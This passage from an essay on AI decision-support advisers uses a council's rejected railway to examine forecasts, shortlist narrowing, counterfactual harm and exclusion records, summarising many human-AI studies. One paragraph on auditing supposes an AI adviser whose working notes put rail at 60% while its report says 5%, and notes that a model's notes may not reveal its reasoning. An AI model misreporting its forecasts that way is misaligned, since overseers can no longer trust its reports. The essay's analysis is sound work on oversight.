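The second term subtracts the gap expected from chance alone. Suppose eight of ten comparable regions got their railway. For a forecast of 30%, the estimate is 0.25 − 0.018 = 0.232, which indicates an error of nearly 50 points. For a forecast of 90%, it is 0.01 − 0.018 = −0.008, which shows no sign of error. The formula needs at least two cases for each option, and with only two the estimate would be very rough. The formula also removes the reward for publishing 5% instead of 90% in the original rail example, because both forecasts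 have an expected gap of zero.

Regions that tried a plan may still have had advantages that the council lacks, such as easy ground to build on. The most useful comparisons are therefore with places that adopted the plan for reasons unrelated to its chances of success, such as a national rule that required neighbouring towns to share transport funding.

Researchers can try every option in a simulation. *RehearsalBench* (2026) uses simulated banks to grade AI forecasts of how much interventions would change the results, compared with making no change. It can therefore grade forecasts even for interventions that no real manager would choose. But the interventions' effects and the callers' patience are assumptions, which the benchmark varies to be more or less favourable to automation. If a simulation of the ten towns assumed that neighbours never cooperate, it would reproduce the adviser's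 verdict on rail without providing evidence for it.

### Reviewing a rejection later

When the adviser rejects a plan, a council can also have it state its reasons as forecasts that later events can prove right or wrong. *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) proposes recording each forecast with a fixed, checkable milestone so that nobody can reinterpret it afterwards. Later results help improve the next version of the forecasting system but don't change the recorded forecast. The new version replaces the old one only if it does better on cases set aside for the test.

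Milestones for a rejected plan have to be observable even if nobody tries it. An adviser assessing a proposed railway might predict that a ground survey will find unstable soil, or that construction prices will rise by at least 20% within two years. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists ways to grade advice that determines what people do, including by using outcomes observed before the decision and substitutes for the final outcome. If the survey finds solid ground, the adviser's prediction is recorded as wrong, even though the railway might still have failed for another reason.

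Reviewers can also examine how the adviser reached its figure. Chan suggests paying human experts the same fee whatever happens and penalising them if an audit finds that they misreported their beliefs. The expert then gains nothing by making events more predictable. The audit has to detect misreporting reliably, and Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an AI system. A council can penalise the supplier instead, for example by ending the contract if the adviser's working notes put rail at 60% but its report put it at 5%. But a model's notes may not show how it reached its answer, so matching figures don't prove that the report was honest.

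## Deciding how far to narrow the list

An adviser with an honest forecast for every plan still has to decide how many to show. The council's adviser dropped every plan with a forecast below 20%, including the railway, so the council never considered it. But showing every plan may make three good ones hard to find among fifty poor ones.

### The case for a shorter list

If a council's staff have 60 hours to spare and each plan takes 20 hours to examine properly, they can examine three. With thirty plans, they would have two hours for each and would probably judge most of them badly. Some plans, such as a tunnel that would cost ten times the town's budget, deserve no time.

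*Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) summarises research on shoppers going back to 1974, which also suggests that people's decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. The decline is smaller for people who already know what they want. Later research treats the number of options and the number of facts about each as separate burdens, so a list of five plans with forty figures each may still be too much. Several of the AI shopping agents in the simulated market also made worse purchases when their searches returned more businesses.

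Offering a short list and letting people go outside it is an obvious compromise, but it can lead to less accurate answers than holding them to the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers about distorted photographs. Each photograph showed one of 16 things, such as a bear, a boat or a clock, and an image classifier drew up a list of likely answers. Some participants had to choose from the list, while others could also pick "Other" and give a different answer. Without help, people were right 76% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time. At every setting that performed well, people who had to stay on the list were right more often than people who could leave it.

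People with the extra freedom sometimes found a right answer that the list lacked. More often, they answered wrongly when the right answer was on the list. A stricter rule would not have prevented all of these errors, because some were wrong choices from the list. But the participants were not experts, and the classifier was better at the task than they were. By contrast, a councillor who has just heard from five neighbouring mayors that they want a railway may know more about its chances than the adviser does.

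### The wildfire study

The strongest evidence for narrowing comes from a firefighting game. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, recruited 1,600 people to play it ten times each. The forest is a grid of 100 squares, some of them on fire. At each turn, the player picks one burning square to put out. The fire then spreads at random to neighbouring squares, more easily where the trees are dense. A burning square left alone burns out after three turns. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of squares still healthy.

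An AI system trained on 150,000 games rated the burning squares at every turn. Players could click only on squares rated close to the best, and the others appeared faded. The researchers varied how close a rating had to be, from a setting that left almost no choice to one that left every burning square available, with 400 games at each setting.

At the best setting, players lost 29.65% fewer squares to fire than people playing without restrictions and 2.31% fewer than the AI playing alone. For every 100 squares that unrestricted players lost, the AI alone would have lost about 72, and players with the narrowed choice about 70. Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI's skill, and the players' own judgment added a small but statistically significant gain.

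The rule behind the narrowing first puts the AI's ratings on a scale from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best:

scaled score = (rating − lowest rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating)

It then keeps every action whose scaled score is within a margin ε of the best:

keep the action if its scaled score ≥ 1 − ε

A margin of 0 leaves only the AI's highest-scoring action, and a margin of 1 leaves every action. Players did best with margins between about 0.08 and 0.12. The system also adds a small random boost to every score except the highest, so an action just outside the margin sometimes gets in. This makes average results change smoothly as the margin changes, whereas without the boost a tiny change in the margin could add or remove an action.

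That smoothness makes the margin easier to tune. Straitouri and colleagues wrote a bandit algorithm, a method for finding the best of several choices by trying them and concentrating on those that do well. It works in four steps:

1. Split the range of margins from 0 to 1 into two halves.
2. Have people play a number of games at the midpoint of each interval, and average the results.
3. Discard any interval whose average falls too far below the best one.
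4. Halve the intervals that remain, and test their midpoints with more games.

The steps repeat until the budget of games runs out. Similar margins give similar results, so the result at an interval's midpoint is a fair guide to the rest of the interval. When the researchers ran the algorithm on their study data, it came closer to the best margin than a method that spread the same number of games evenly across 100 intervals. One run they illustrate had a budget of 30,000 games.

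The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one toy game. They also used the same margin at every turn, although players may need more freedom in some situations than in others.

### What the rule does to the railway

Suppose the council's adviser applies this rule, without the random boost, to the three transport projects. The result depends on whether the adviser gives the rail line a 5% or a 90% chance.

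| Option | Expected value with rail at 5% | Scaled score | Expected value with rail at 90% | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lanes | 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.19 |
| Wider road | 28.5 | 0.67 | 28.5 | 0 |
| Rail line | 5 | 0 | 90 | 1 |

If the adviser puts rail at 5%, a margin of 0.4 keeps the bus lanes and the road. At the margins that worked best in the wildfire game, the council would see only the bus lanes. Rail returns only at a margin of 1, when the rule no longer narrows the list. If the adviser puts rail at 90%, a margin of 0.4 keeps only rail. The adviser's errors therefore affect which options the council sees, and a margin wide enough to allow for ordinary errors doesn't protect against a large one.

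In the game, tuning the margin can compensate for a poor adviser. If the AI often rated good squares too low, players with a wider margin would save more forest, and the algorithm would move towards wider margins. The towns don't have a series of railways to learn from, and if a forecast of 5% caused their railway to fail, the failure would seem to confirm the forecast.

Scaling causes another problem when an adviser applies it separately to each list. The worst option always scores 0, even if it is almost as good as the best. If a council had only two plans, worth 40 and 39, any margin below 1 would remove the second. Adding a terrible plan, on the other hand, can keep a weak one on the list. If rail is still at 5% and someone proposes a project with an expected value of −60, rail's scaled score rises from 0 to 0.65, which is enough to keep it on the list with a margin of 0.4. An adviser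 that narrows policy options should therefore state its margin in the units the council cares about, for example by keeping every plan within 15 points of the best.

### People who would have chosen rightly alone

A narrowed list can improve accuracy on average while making some people's answers worse. Suppose 100 people answer a question without help and 76 get it right. With a narrowed list, 82 get it right. The list may have helped ten people and harmed four who would have been right without it.

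Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. They assume that removing wrong answers from a list never turns a person's right choice into a wrong one. On that assumption, a list harms only people who would have chosen the right answer and don't find it there:

harm = P(the person is right alone, and the list omits the right answer)

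An auditor can estimate this harm before anyone uses the adviser by running it on past decisions that people made without it. Suppose that in 6 of 200 past cases, people chose correctly but the adviser's list would have left out their choice. The estimated harm is then 3%. To guarantee a limit on harm in future cases, the researchers add one imaginary harmful case to the record, which gives 7 out of 201, or about 3.5%. Because of the added case, even a record with no harmful cases must contain at least 99 cases to guarantee a limit of 1%.

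Nobody can verify the assumption for an individual, because the same person can't face the same choice afresh with two different lists. The researchers also offer a weaker version, which requires only that shorter lists do not make people less accurate on average. Experiments can check that version, but it gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one.

Straitouri and colleagues tested their method on the same kind of distorted photographs, with lists from five different classifiers. Every setting that narrowed the choice caused some harm on average, although a list that kept the right answer harmed nobody. Reducing harm also conflicted with raising accuracy, and the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit on harm. So whoever sets the margin has to decide how many people the adviser may mislead to help the rest. The method counts every wrong answer as equally bad, which suits photographs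 better than policies. A council loses far more by missing out on a railway worth 90 than by choosing the second-best route for a bus lane.

An adviser can reduce this harm by asking people for their own options first. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), a person lists the answers they consider plausible, and an AI system then removes some and adds others. The user limits how often the system may drop a right answer that the person had listed and how often it may fail to add a right answer that the person had missed. Noorani and colleagues prove that the shortest lists within these limits use two cut-offs, one for the person's suggestions and one for everything else. For example, the system might keep a person's suggestion if its probability is at least 2%, but add a new option only if its probability is above 15%. With these cut-offs,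 a forecast of 5% would not have removed "rail" if the council had listed it.

In tests on photographs, medical cases and numerical estimates, the joint lists contained the right answer more often than lists from the person or the AI alone, were shorter, or both. A follow-up, *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to conversations, in which the AI's replies may change what the person suggests next. Users can decide what counts as having had the right answer, such as mentioning it once or insisting on it twice in a row. The system adjusts its cut-offs after each case, once the right answer is known, but a council that turns down a railway never finds out which answer was right.

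### How many options to show

The best length for a list also depends on how much the adviser knows about what the user wants. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model a shopper who describes what they want to an AI assistant, receives *n* recommendations and picks the best one. Describing preferences takes effort, and so does searching the list. The shopper's payoff is

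quality of the match − (cost of describing preferences) − λ log *n*

where λ measures how tiring it is to search. Because the search cost grows with the logarithm of *n*, going from 10 recommendations to 20 adds no more effort than going from 1 to 2.

In the model, the list should be longer when the shopper leaves more features unmentioned. Someone who asks for headphones without mentioning price or style needs to see both cheap and expensive ones, for sport and for the office. Each additional unmentioned feature multiplies the number of combinations to cover. Dong and colleagues give a case with 15 relevant features in which the best list has 15 products, though the growth rate they report for it would give about nine.

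They also find that the right balance depends on how the assistant chooses its recommendations. If it samples products that the shopper might like, it is often best to combine a partial description with a list of moderate length. If a developer has tuned it to give the shopper's description the right amount of weight, it is best to rely on whichever takes less effort, describing or searching.

A council that asks for "realistic transport projects" has said almost nothing about what it wants, including whether it would work with its neighbours. This model implies that the adviser should give the council a long list or ask more questions before shortening it. But the model describes shoppers who recognise the best product as soon as they see it. Assessing a railway may take months, so the work added by serious policy options probably grows in proportion to their number. That favours shorter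 lists than the model suggests, at least for the plans that staff will study in depth.

### Advice that stops people from checking

Narrowing also affects what people investigate. A council that believes rail has no chance won't pay for a ground survey or call the neighbouring mayors, even though either might show the adviser was wrong.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that accurate advice can make decisions worse in this way, even when the person receiving it is perfectly rational. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient whose condition is one of three kinds.

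| Condition | Share of patients | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without AI, the doctor orders tests before deciding. The resulting decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average. Subtracting 0.244 for the doctor's time and effort on the tests leaves 0.120.

Now suppose an AI system identifies every severe case correctly but can't distinguish between the other two. The doctor treats the severe cases. Treatment would harm two thirds of the remaining patients, and further testing is no longer worth the doctor's effort, so the doctor treats none of them. The decisions are now worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 per patient, a fall of 17.6%. The doctor is better off, because 0.300 with no testing is more than 0.120, but the patients with mild conditions whom testing would have found are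 worse off.

The researchers prove that this cannot happen when there are only two possible conditions. With three or more, advice can also draw attention to the wrong distinctions. In another example, a system sorts cases into three urgent categories and one routine category. Its advice makes the routine category look more likely, so the user spends less effort telling the urgent ones apart. The loss in this example is under 1%. The researchers also show that wherever advice can be harmful, making it more informative can lower the quality of decisions before raising it.

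These are worked examples, so they don't show how often real advisers have this effect. They do suggest that an audit should record which tests, searches and checks people skip after receiving advice, as Chen and colleagues recommend. When people save effort by skipping a check, the loss often falls on someone else. For example, councillors who skip the ground survey save some work, but the town's residents lose the railway.

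A council can estimate whether a check is worthwhile. Suppose it thinks there is a one in ten chance that the adviser is wrong and rail has a 90% chance. If a check would reveal the error, and switching from bus lanes to rail would then gain the council 50 points, the check is worth 5 points on average. That gain easily justifies a few telephone calls. But the council can do this calculation only if it knows that the adviser considered rail and rejected it.

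### Why probability alone is a poor cut-off

A cut-off such as "drop everything below 20%" ignores how much each plan would be worth. Suppose the council could bid for a national research campus worth 600 to the town, with a 10% chance of success. The bid's expected value is 60, compared with 40 for the bus lanes. The bid is the better choice by expected value, but the cut-off removes it.

If failure is worth 0, a plan worth V beats the bus lanes when its probability *p* satisfies

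p > 40/V

| Worth if it succeeds | Probability needed to beat the bus lanes |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 200 | 20% |
| 600 | 6.7% |

A 20% cut-off is therefore right only for plans worth exactly 200. It is too lenient for less valuable plans and too strict for more valuable ones. Being too strict is the more serious error. If the adviser keeps a plan worth 100 with a 30% chance, the council wastes some time before choosing the bus lanes. But if the adviser drops the campus, the council loses 20 points and has no reason to look for the mistake. The cut-off is most likely to wrongly exclude ambitious plans, because they are often both unlikely and valuable. Under Lawford-Smith's account of feasibility, people could still pursue these plans.

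The cost of failure can change the answer. If an unsuccessful bid would cost the town 30 points in wasted preparation, the campus is worth

0.10 × 600 − 0.90 × 30 = 33

The bus lanes are then the better choice. A council might also reject the bid because it can't bear a 90% chance of spending the money and getting nothing. These are good reasons to turn down a plan, but they depend on what the council values and how much risk it can accept, which the 10% forecast doesn't measure.

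Unlikely plans also look better to someone who can try several. A 20% cut-off would remove ten independent projects that each have a 10% chance of success, but a foundation that funded all ten would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

An adviser that doesn't know what success is worth to the user can still say how much it would have to be worth to justify choosing a plan. For the campus, it could say, "At a 10% chance, this beats the bus lanes only if success would be worth more than 400 to you." The council can then decide whether success is worth that much to it. The probability should be the plan's chance of success if the council tries it.

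### When narrowing is safe

The wildfire game had four features that make strict narrowing reasonable. The railway decision has none of them in full.

| Condition | Wildfire game | Ten towns' railway |
|---|---|---|
| People know the possible actions | Every burning square is on the screen | Nobody may have thought of the best plan |
| People can measure the results | The game counts healthy squares within minutes | Benefits take decades, and residents value them differently |
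| The decision recurs | Participants played 16,000 games | The towns may decide once in a generation |
| Forecasts do not affect outcomes | The AI's ratings do not change how fire spreads | A published 5% keeps the towns from committing |

If the list of actions is incomplete, no choice of margin will add an option that the adviser never rated. If people can't measure results, they can't tell whether a shorter list helped. Without repeated decisions, the adviser has no data for tuning the margin and can't collect the 99 past cases needed to set a 1% limit on harm, even with a perfect record. And if forecasts affect outcomes, the results may make a list seem right even though it left out the best plan.

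One-off policy choices are never repeated, and most have alternatives that aren't on the list. Their results can usually be measured in part, through passenger numbers or construction costs for example, but only when it is too late to correct the list. Whether the forecast affects the outcome varies more from case to case. A confidential estimate of whether the ground will support a tunnel doesn't change the ground, so a council can treat it much like a rain forecast. But an estimate of whether other towns will join a project may determine whether they join.

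Many routine public decisions are more like the game. A council that replaces hundreds of street lamps a year knows where every lamp is and soon finds out which ones fail, and its forecasts don't affect how long a bulb lasts. An adviser could reasonably show the repair crew only the twenty lamps most likely to fail, and the council could adjust that number each year. For the railway, the safest reasons for removing a plan are hard constraints that the council has checked for itself, such as a legal ban that will outlast the deadline.

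## Keeping neglected options in view

An adviser can shorten a list and still show what it removed. If the council's list of two projects had ended with a line giving the 5% forecast for the railway and the reason for it, a councillor could have asked what would happen if six towns committed.

Many organisations compare too few options even without an AI adviser. In *Surprising but true*, Nutt (1999) studied 356 decisions at medium-sized and large organisations in the United States and Canada by interviewing the people involved. Managers developed more than one option in fewer than 20% of these decisions. Those decisions succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the rest. One air-conditioning company accepted an outside firm's idea for a solar heat pump and tried for eight years to make a key part, without success. Its chief executive never looked for another way to provide energy-efficient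 heating, and gave up only when energy became cheaper.

These figures don't prove that the extra options caused the successes. Nutt counted a decision as successful if the organisation was still using it two years later, and a bad decision can last that long. Managers with more time or support may also have found it easier both to develop alternatives and to carry out their choice.

### A trial with intensive care doctors

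An experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gives little support for the obvious remedy of a longer list of options. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested three ways of presenting AI advice to 228 American critical care physicians. The doctors decided how much fluid to give each patient and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. For each patient, the AI system found 100 similar cases in hospital records and compared the death rates under 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressors. In a check against the records of 6,928 other patients, the treatments it recommended looked better overall than those their doctors had chosen, but not in some kinds of complex case.

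The experiment used six complex cases because doctors most want help with those. Five sepsis experts, who had not seen the AI's advice, rated the 14 to 16 treatments available for each patient, and the researchers counted the top-rated ones as optimal. Each doctor decided at least four cases, one of them without advice. In the others, the doctor saw a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

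| Advice | Optimal choices | Estimate if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors did not do significantly better or worse with any format than without help. They did significantly better with a single recommendation than with warnings, but the recommendation's advantage over options to consider could be due to chance. They also did far better with the recommendation than they would have by following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan. These treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further from the advice.

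Advice can effectively remove an option that is still on the screen. In three of the six cases, the AI wrongly warned against good treatments. Unaided doctors chose those treatments 15.5% of the time, compared with 4.1% for doctors who saw the warnings, so the warnings put off roughly three in four doctors who would otherwise have chosen them. In the other three cases, the warnings were sound but made almost no difference, because few doctors wanted those treatments anyway. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data and it rests on only three cases.

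The doctors who saw options to consider chose one of them 38.5% of the time, while unaided doctors chose one of the same options 15.6% of the time. The doctors who saw the lists were not clearly more likely to follow good ones than poor ones. One complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A longer shortlist can therefore add bad options as well as good ones, and doctors may spend their effort comparing the AI's suggestions instead of thinking about the patient.

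The trial varied which treatments the AI emphasised, but every doctor could still see and choose any available treatment. A council that has never heard of the railway is in a worse position than those doctors. The results support putting one clear recommendation at the top of the council's advice note, with the full list of options visible below it.

The doctors also chose conditional plans, such as giving some fluid and adding a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond, which the AI could not suggest because they were not among its 12 combinations. In one case, doctors who saw a recommendation chose a conditional plan 24 percentage points more often than unaided doctors. The rail pledge is also a conditional plan, so an adviser that can only compare "commit" with "don't commit" will never propose it.

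Extra alternatives can make people more willing to leave an existing plan. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 American doctors two cases, one about a patient with hip pain and one about a patient asking for more opioids. Doctors offered one alternative to the current plan chose the alternative 44% of the time, while doctors offered two or more chose one of them 62% of the time. In the opioid case, three or four alternatives had no more effect than two. In an influential earlier experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, adding a second alternative instead reduced the share of doctors who left the current plan from 47% to 28%. Altinger and colleagues designed the alternatives to be equally good, so their trial shows that the number of options affects what people choose, but not that more options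 lead to better choices.

### Write down options before reading a forecast

The council can have each councillor list at least three ways to improve transport before anyone opens the adviser's report. A clerk then merges the lists without ranking them and passes them to the adviser, which must respond to every item. The adviser could also apply a lower cut-off to the councillors' suggestions than to the options it adds, as in the method Noorani and colleagues tested.

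AI suggestions can narrow people's ideas. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people came up with an idea and then refined it with an AI model. Their ideas became less varied when the model offered suggestions or led the conversation. A list that people write before using AI preserves what they thought of by themselves.

There is less reason to expect better decisions. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes experiments that made it harder for people to agree with an AI system without thinking, for example by making them decide before they saw its recommendation. Participants accepted wrong recommendations slightly less often, but their overall performance did not improve significantly, and they disliked the procedures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice,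 reports that about 90% of the studies it covers had people decide before seeing the advice. Researchers do this mainly to measure how much the advice changes people's minds, and a study in which everyone decides first can't show whether deciding first helps.

Writing the lists might take half an hour of a meeting. They won't include a railway if nobody in the room has thought of one, so the council should also ask residents and neighbouring mayors for options. Councillors who have publicly named a favourite may defend it against good evidence, so the lists should be anonymous.

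### Have one adviser propose and another forecast

An adviser that both proposes plans and forecasts their success may never mention a plan it expects to fail. The council can instead tell one adviser to propose ways of reaching a goal without judging whether they are realistic, and require another, preferably from a different developer, to forecast the success of every proposal.

AI models produce many good ideas, but the ideas tend to resemble one another. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares human and AI ideas for products aimed at college students. The AI ideas were seven times more likely to be among the top tenth that people were most willing to buy, but they were more alike than the human ideas. Asking for more AI ideas covered more of the range of human ideas, and coverage was still growing at 1,000 ideas, although some parts of that range remained hard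 to reach.

The same research suggests that AI models work best when people direct them to specific unmet needs. The council could ask how someone without a car could reach the regional hospital within forty minutes, instead of asking for "transport projects". It could also ask separately for plans that need other towns' help.

Someone then has to sort the proposals and may drop a good plan when merging near-duplicates. Separating the advisers also helps little if both run on the same model. Even a different forecaster could give rail a 5% chance, so the council still has to ask what would happen if at least six towns committed.

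### Record every exclusion

The council will usually have to set some plans aside. It should record each one with its chance of success if tried, the reason for setting it aside, and what would have to change for the council to reconsider it. For the railway, the reason might be "no other town has committed", and the change might be "five other towns sign the pledge". A councillor can check that reason by phoning the other nine towns. The record also helps an auditor check untested forecasts later.

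*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) describes an AI system that supports decisions in a similar way. The system compares treatments, lists the questions doctors must settle before starting one, and plans for changes in the patient's condition. The study did not measure whether patients benefited.

A list of exclusions resembles the sepsis trial's options to avoid, so it could put people off the plans it is meant to protect. "Not studied further" is therefore a better heading than "unrealistic". Each entry should also give a probability. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged from an image whether someone was over 21, after an AI system told them which answer was "more likely". The paper concludes that people may not treat such wording as evidence of a known strength, and it leaves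 a comparison with stated probabilities to future work. In the council's case, "unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 45% chance, and at 45% rail would be the best option.

The record could also give the evidence for and against each plan. Miller proposed that AI systems present such evidence and let users decide which options to examine, instead of recommending one answer and defending it. Miller's own example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, shows why a record of exclusions is still necessary. The tool starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights only the three it rates as likely.

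Experiments on this proposal have had mixed results. In *From Evidence to Decision*, Le and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction with the evidence about it, and others saw the evidence about all three price ranges without a prediction. Those who saw no prediction made slightly better probability estimates, with an average Brier score of 0.267 against 0.290 (lower is better). They also agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often (53% of cases against 74%), but disagreed with its correct predictions more often (24% against 18%).

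The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favors any format that makes people rely on it less. People followed the AI when it was wrong or rejected it when it was right in about 39% of cases when they saw all the evidence, and in 46% when they saw a prediction. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, the figures would have been about 27% and 23%, making the prediction the better format.

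Kornowicz (2024) found no significant benefit in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. In the experiment, 375 people estimated the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Participants who could press buttons to see evidence for and against had the worst average score (0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without AI), but the difference could have been due to chance. Only 63% of the participants with these buttons opened the evidence in every round.

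Measuring accuracy alone may also miss part of the effect. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was similar in every format, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they accepted that a theme was present, even if they knew more about the task. People who saw only the evidence needed nearly the same amount of it as those without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

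The council's record should therefore show, without a click, one line of evidence for each plan and one line against it. This keeps the reading short and gives councillors something to test. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who kept an open mind about every diagnosis did little better than those who stuck to one. The best performers chose a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it.

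### Reserve a place for a neglected option

Plans can be recorded and then forgotten, so the council can promise a full study of at least one excluded plan. If staff have time to study three plans, they could study the adviser's two top-ranked plans and one excluded plan. Unlike the random boost in the wildfire study, a reserved place can help even a plan far below the cut-off.

The best candidate is often the plan whose expected value would rise most if its forecast were too pessimistic. The wider road would be worth only 30 even if it were certain to succeed, so studying it further could change the decision only if the bus lanes turned out much worse than expected. Rail would beat the bus lanes if its true chance of success were above 40%, so it should get the place, even though the adviser ranked it last.

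Reserving a place for a neglected plan means that another plan does not get studied. It also gives promoters a reason to exaggerate their plan's value, so someone else should estimate it. Staff might fill the place with an obviously hopeless plan to make their preferred one look better. The council can discourage this by giving the neglected plan as much study time as the others and requiring a written account of the best way to make it work.

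### Set a date to review exclusions

The reason for excluding a plan may stop being true. If this happened each year to 15% of the reasons that still hold, nearly half of the exclusions would rest on outdated reasons after four years. The council should therefore set a review date when it excludes a plan, and the date should come before any step that would be hard to reverse. For rail, the review should come before the council signs a contract for bus lanes. Certain events, such as five towns signing the pledge, should also trigger an early review.

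Reviews take up meeting time and can delay good projects. They also give a plan's supporters repeated chances to reopen a decision they lost. The council can limit this by reopening a plan between review dates only if one of the listed events has happened.

A review can also fail by repeating the original mistake. If the adviser sees its old forecast of 5% and learns that no town has committed since, it may conclude that it was right. The reviewer should therefore make a new forecast before reading the old one. The towns may also have held back only because nobody asked them, so someone should be assigned to run the easiest useful test before the review. For rail, that test is sending the pledge to the other nine councils.

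### Who chooses the neglected options

All these steps give somebody control over the list. A clerk who fills the reserved place could choose a weak plan and leave the railway in the record, much as Romer and Rosenthal's school board could choose the only budget on the ballot. The council could guard against this by choosing at random, consulting several advisers, or letting other people add options.

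A lottery prevents the clerk from picking a favorite. But if the record contains 12 excluded plans and the council draws a different one each year, rail has only a one in three chance of being studied within four years. The lottery also covers only plans that somebody has written down.

Several advisers can suggest plans that one adviser missed. If each has a 70% chance of missing the railway and their gaps are independent, all three of a group of three will miss it about 34% of the time. If they share the same gaps, the figure stays at 70%. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models with different sources and styles of reasoning debate the options and evidence. It is a position paper with a research plan but no test results.

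Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested a simpler arrangement with 348 people. Participants predicted strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether people on a speed date would want to meet again. They made their own prediction first and then saw advice from one, three or five AI systems, each right 70% of the time. Three advisers made predictions more accurate than one did on incomes and dating, but not on reoffending. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further.

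Agreement among the AI advisers made people too ready to give up correct answers. When all three systems were wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task. When one system disagreed with the wrong majority, they kept it 60% to 75% of the time. If three advisers all call the railway unrealistic, councillors may drop it even if they have good reasons to disagree. A council that consults several advisers should look for any that disagree and read their reasons.

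A right to add options draws on knowledge that advisers may lack. For example, any two councillors or fifty residents could put a plan on the list, and the adviser would have to forecast it alongside the others. But a bus company can collect fifty signatures more easily than people who work nights can, so this right may favour groups that are already organised. It also works only if somebody knows that an option is missing.

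The right to add options is the most important of these safeguards because it does not depend on an adviser or a clerk noticing the plan. The council can ask a second adviser to look for further gaps, and hold a lottery when several plans compete for the reserved place. Whoever words the original question will still have some control over which options people consider. For example, "How can we improve transport?" leaves out opening a clinic in the town so that fewer people need to travel. The council should publish the question before it asks for options and let people challenge it.

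### An advice note for the rail decision

The original note listed only two projects:

> **Realistic transport projects**
>
> Bus lanes have an 80% chance of success and an expected value of 40. A wider road has a 95% chance and an expected value of 28.5. We recommend the bus lanes.

The revised note uses the same values. The comparable regions, the tunnel and the shared bus service are invented examples, and the council would fill in the dates.

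**Transport options for the vote on [date]**

**Question:** How can residents travel more easily to neighbouring towns?

I recommend signing the conditional rail pledge and sending it to the other nine councils now. If fewer than five of them sign by [date], I recommend building the bus lanes.

| Option | Chance if tried | Worth if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail line, at least six towns commit | 90% | 100 | 90 |
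| Rail line, fewer than six towns commit | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Bus lanes | 80% | 50 | 40 |
| Wider road | 95% | 30 | 28.5 |

If there is a 20% chance that at least five other towns sign, the pledge with bus lanes as a fallback has an expected value of 0.20 × 90 + 0.80 × 40 = 50 points. Building the bus lanes now is worth 40, so waiting for the other towns is worthwhile unless the delay would lose more than 10 points.

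**Evidence for rail:** Eight of ten comparable regions got their line after at least six towns committed.

**Evidence against rail:** Those regions may have had easier ground, and nobody has surveyed ours.

This forecast may itself keep other towns away if they read that rail has a 5% chance, so anyone who quotes that figure should always include its condition.

We did not study a road tunnel further. It has less than a 1% chance on the current budget because it would cost ten times what the town can spend. We will reconsider it if a national grant covers nearly all the cost.

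**Reserved place:** Two councillors added a bus service shared with two neighbouring towns. Staff will study it and report by [date].

**Adding an option:** Any two councillors or fifty residents can add an option until [date]. It will receive a forecast before the vote.

We will review this list on [date], before the council signs a contract for bus lanes. We will review it earlier if five other towns sign the pledge or the railway company changes its terms. The reviewer will make new forecasts before reading the ones here.
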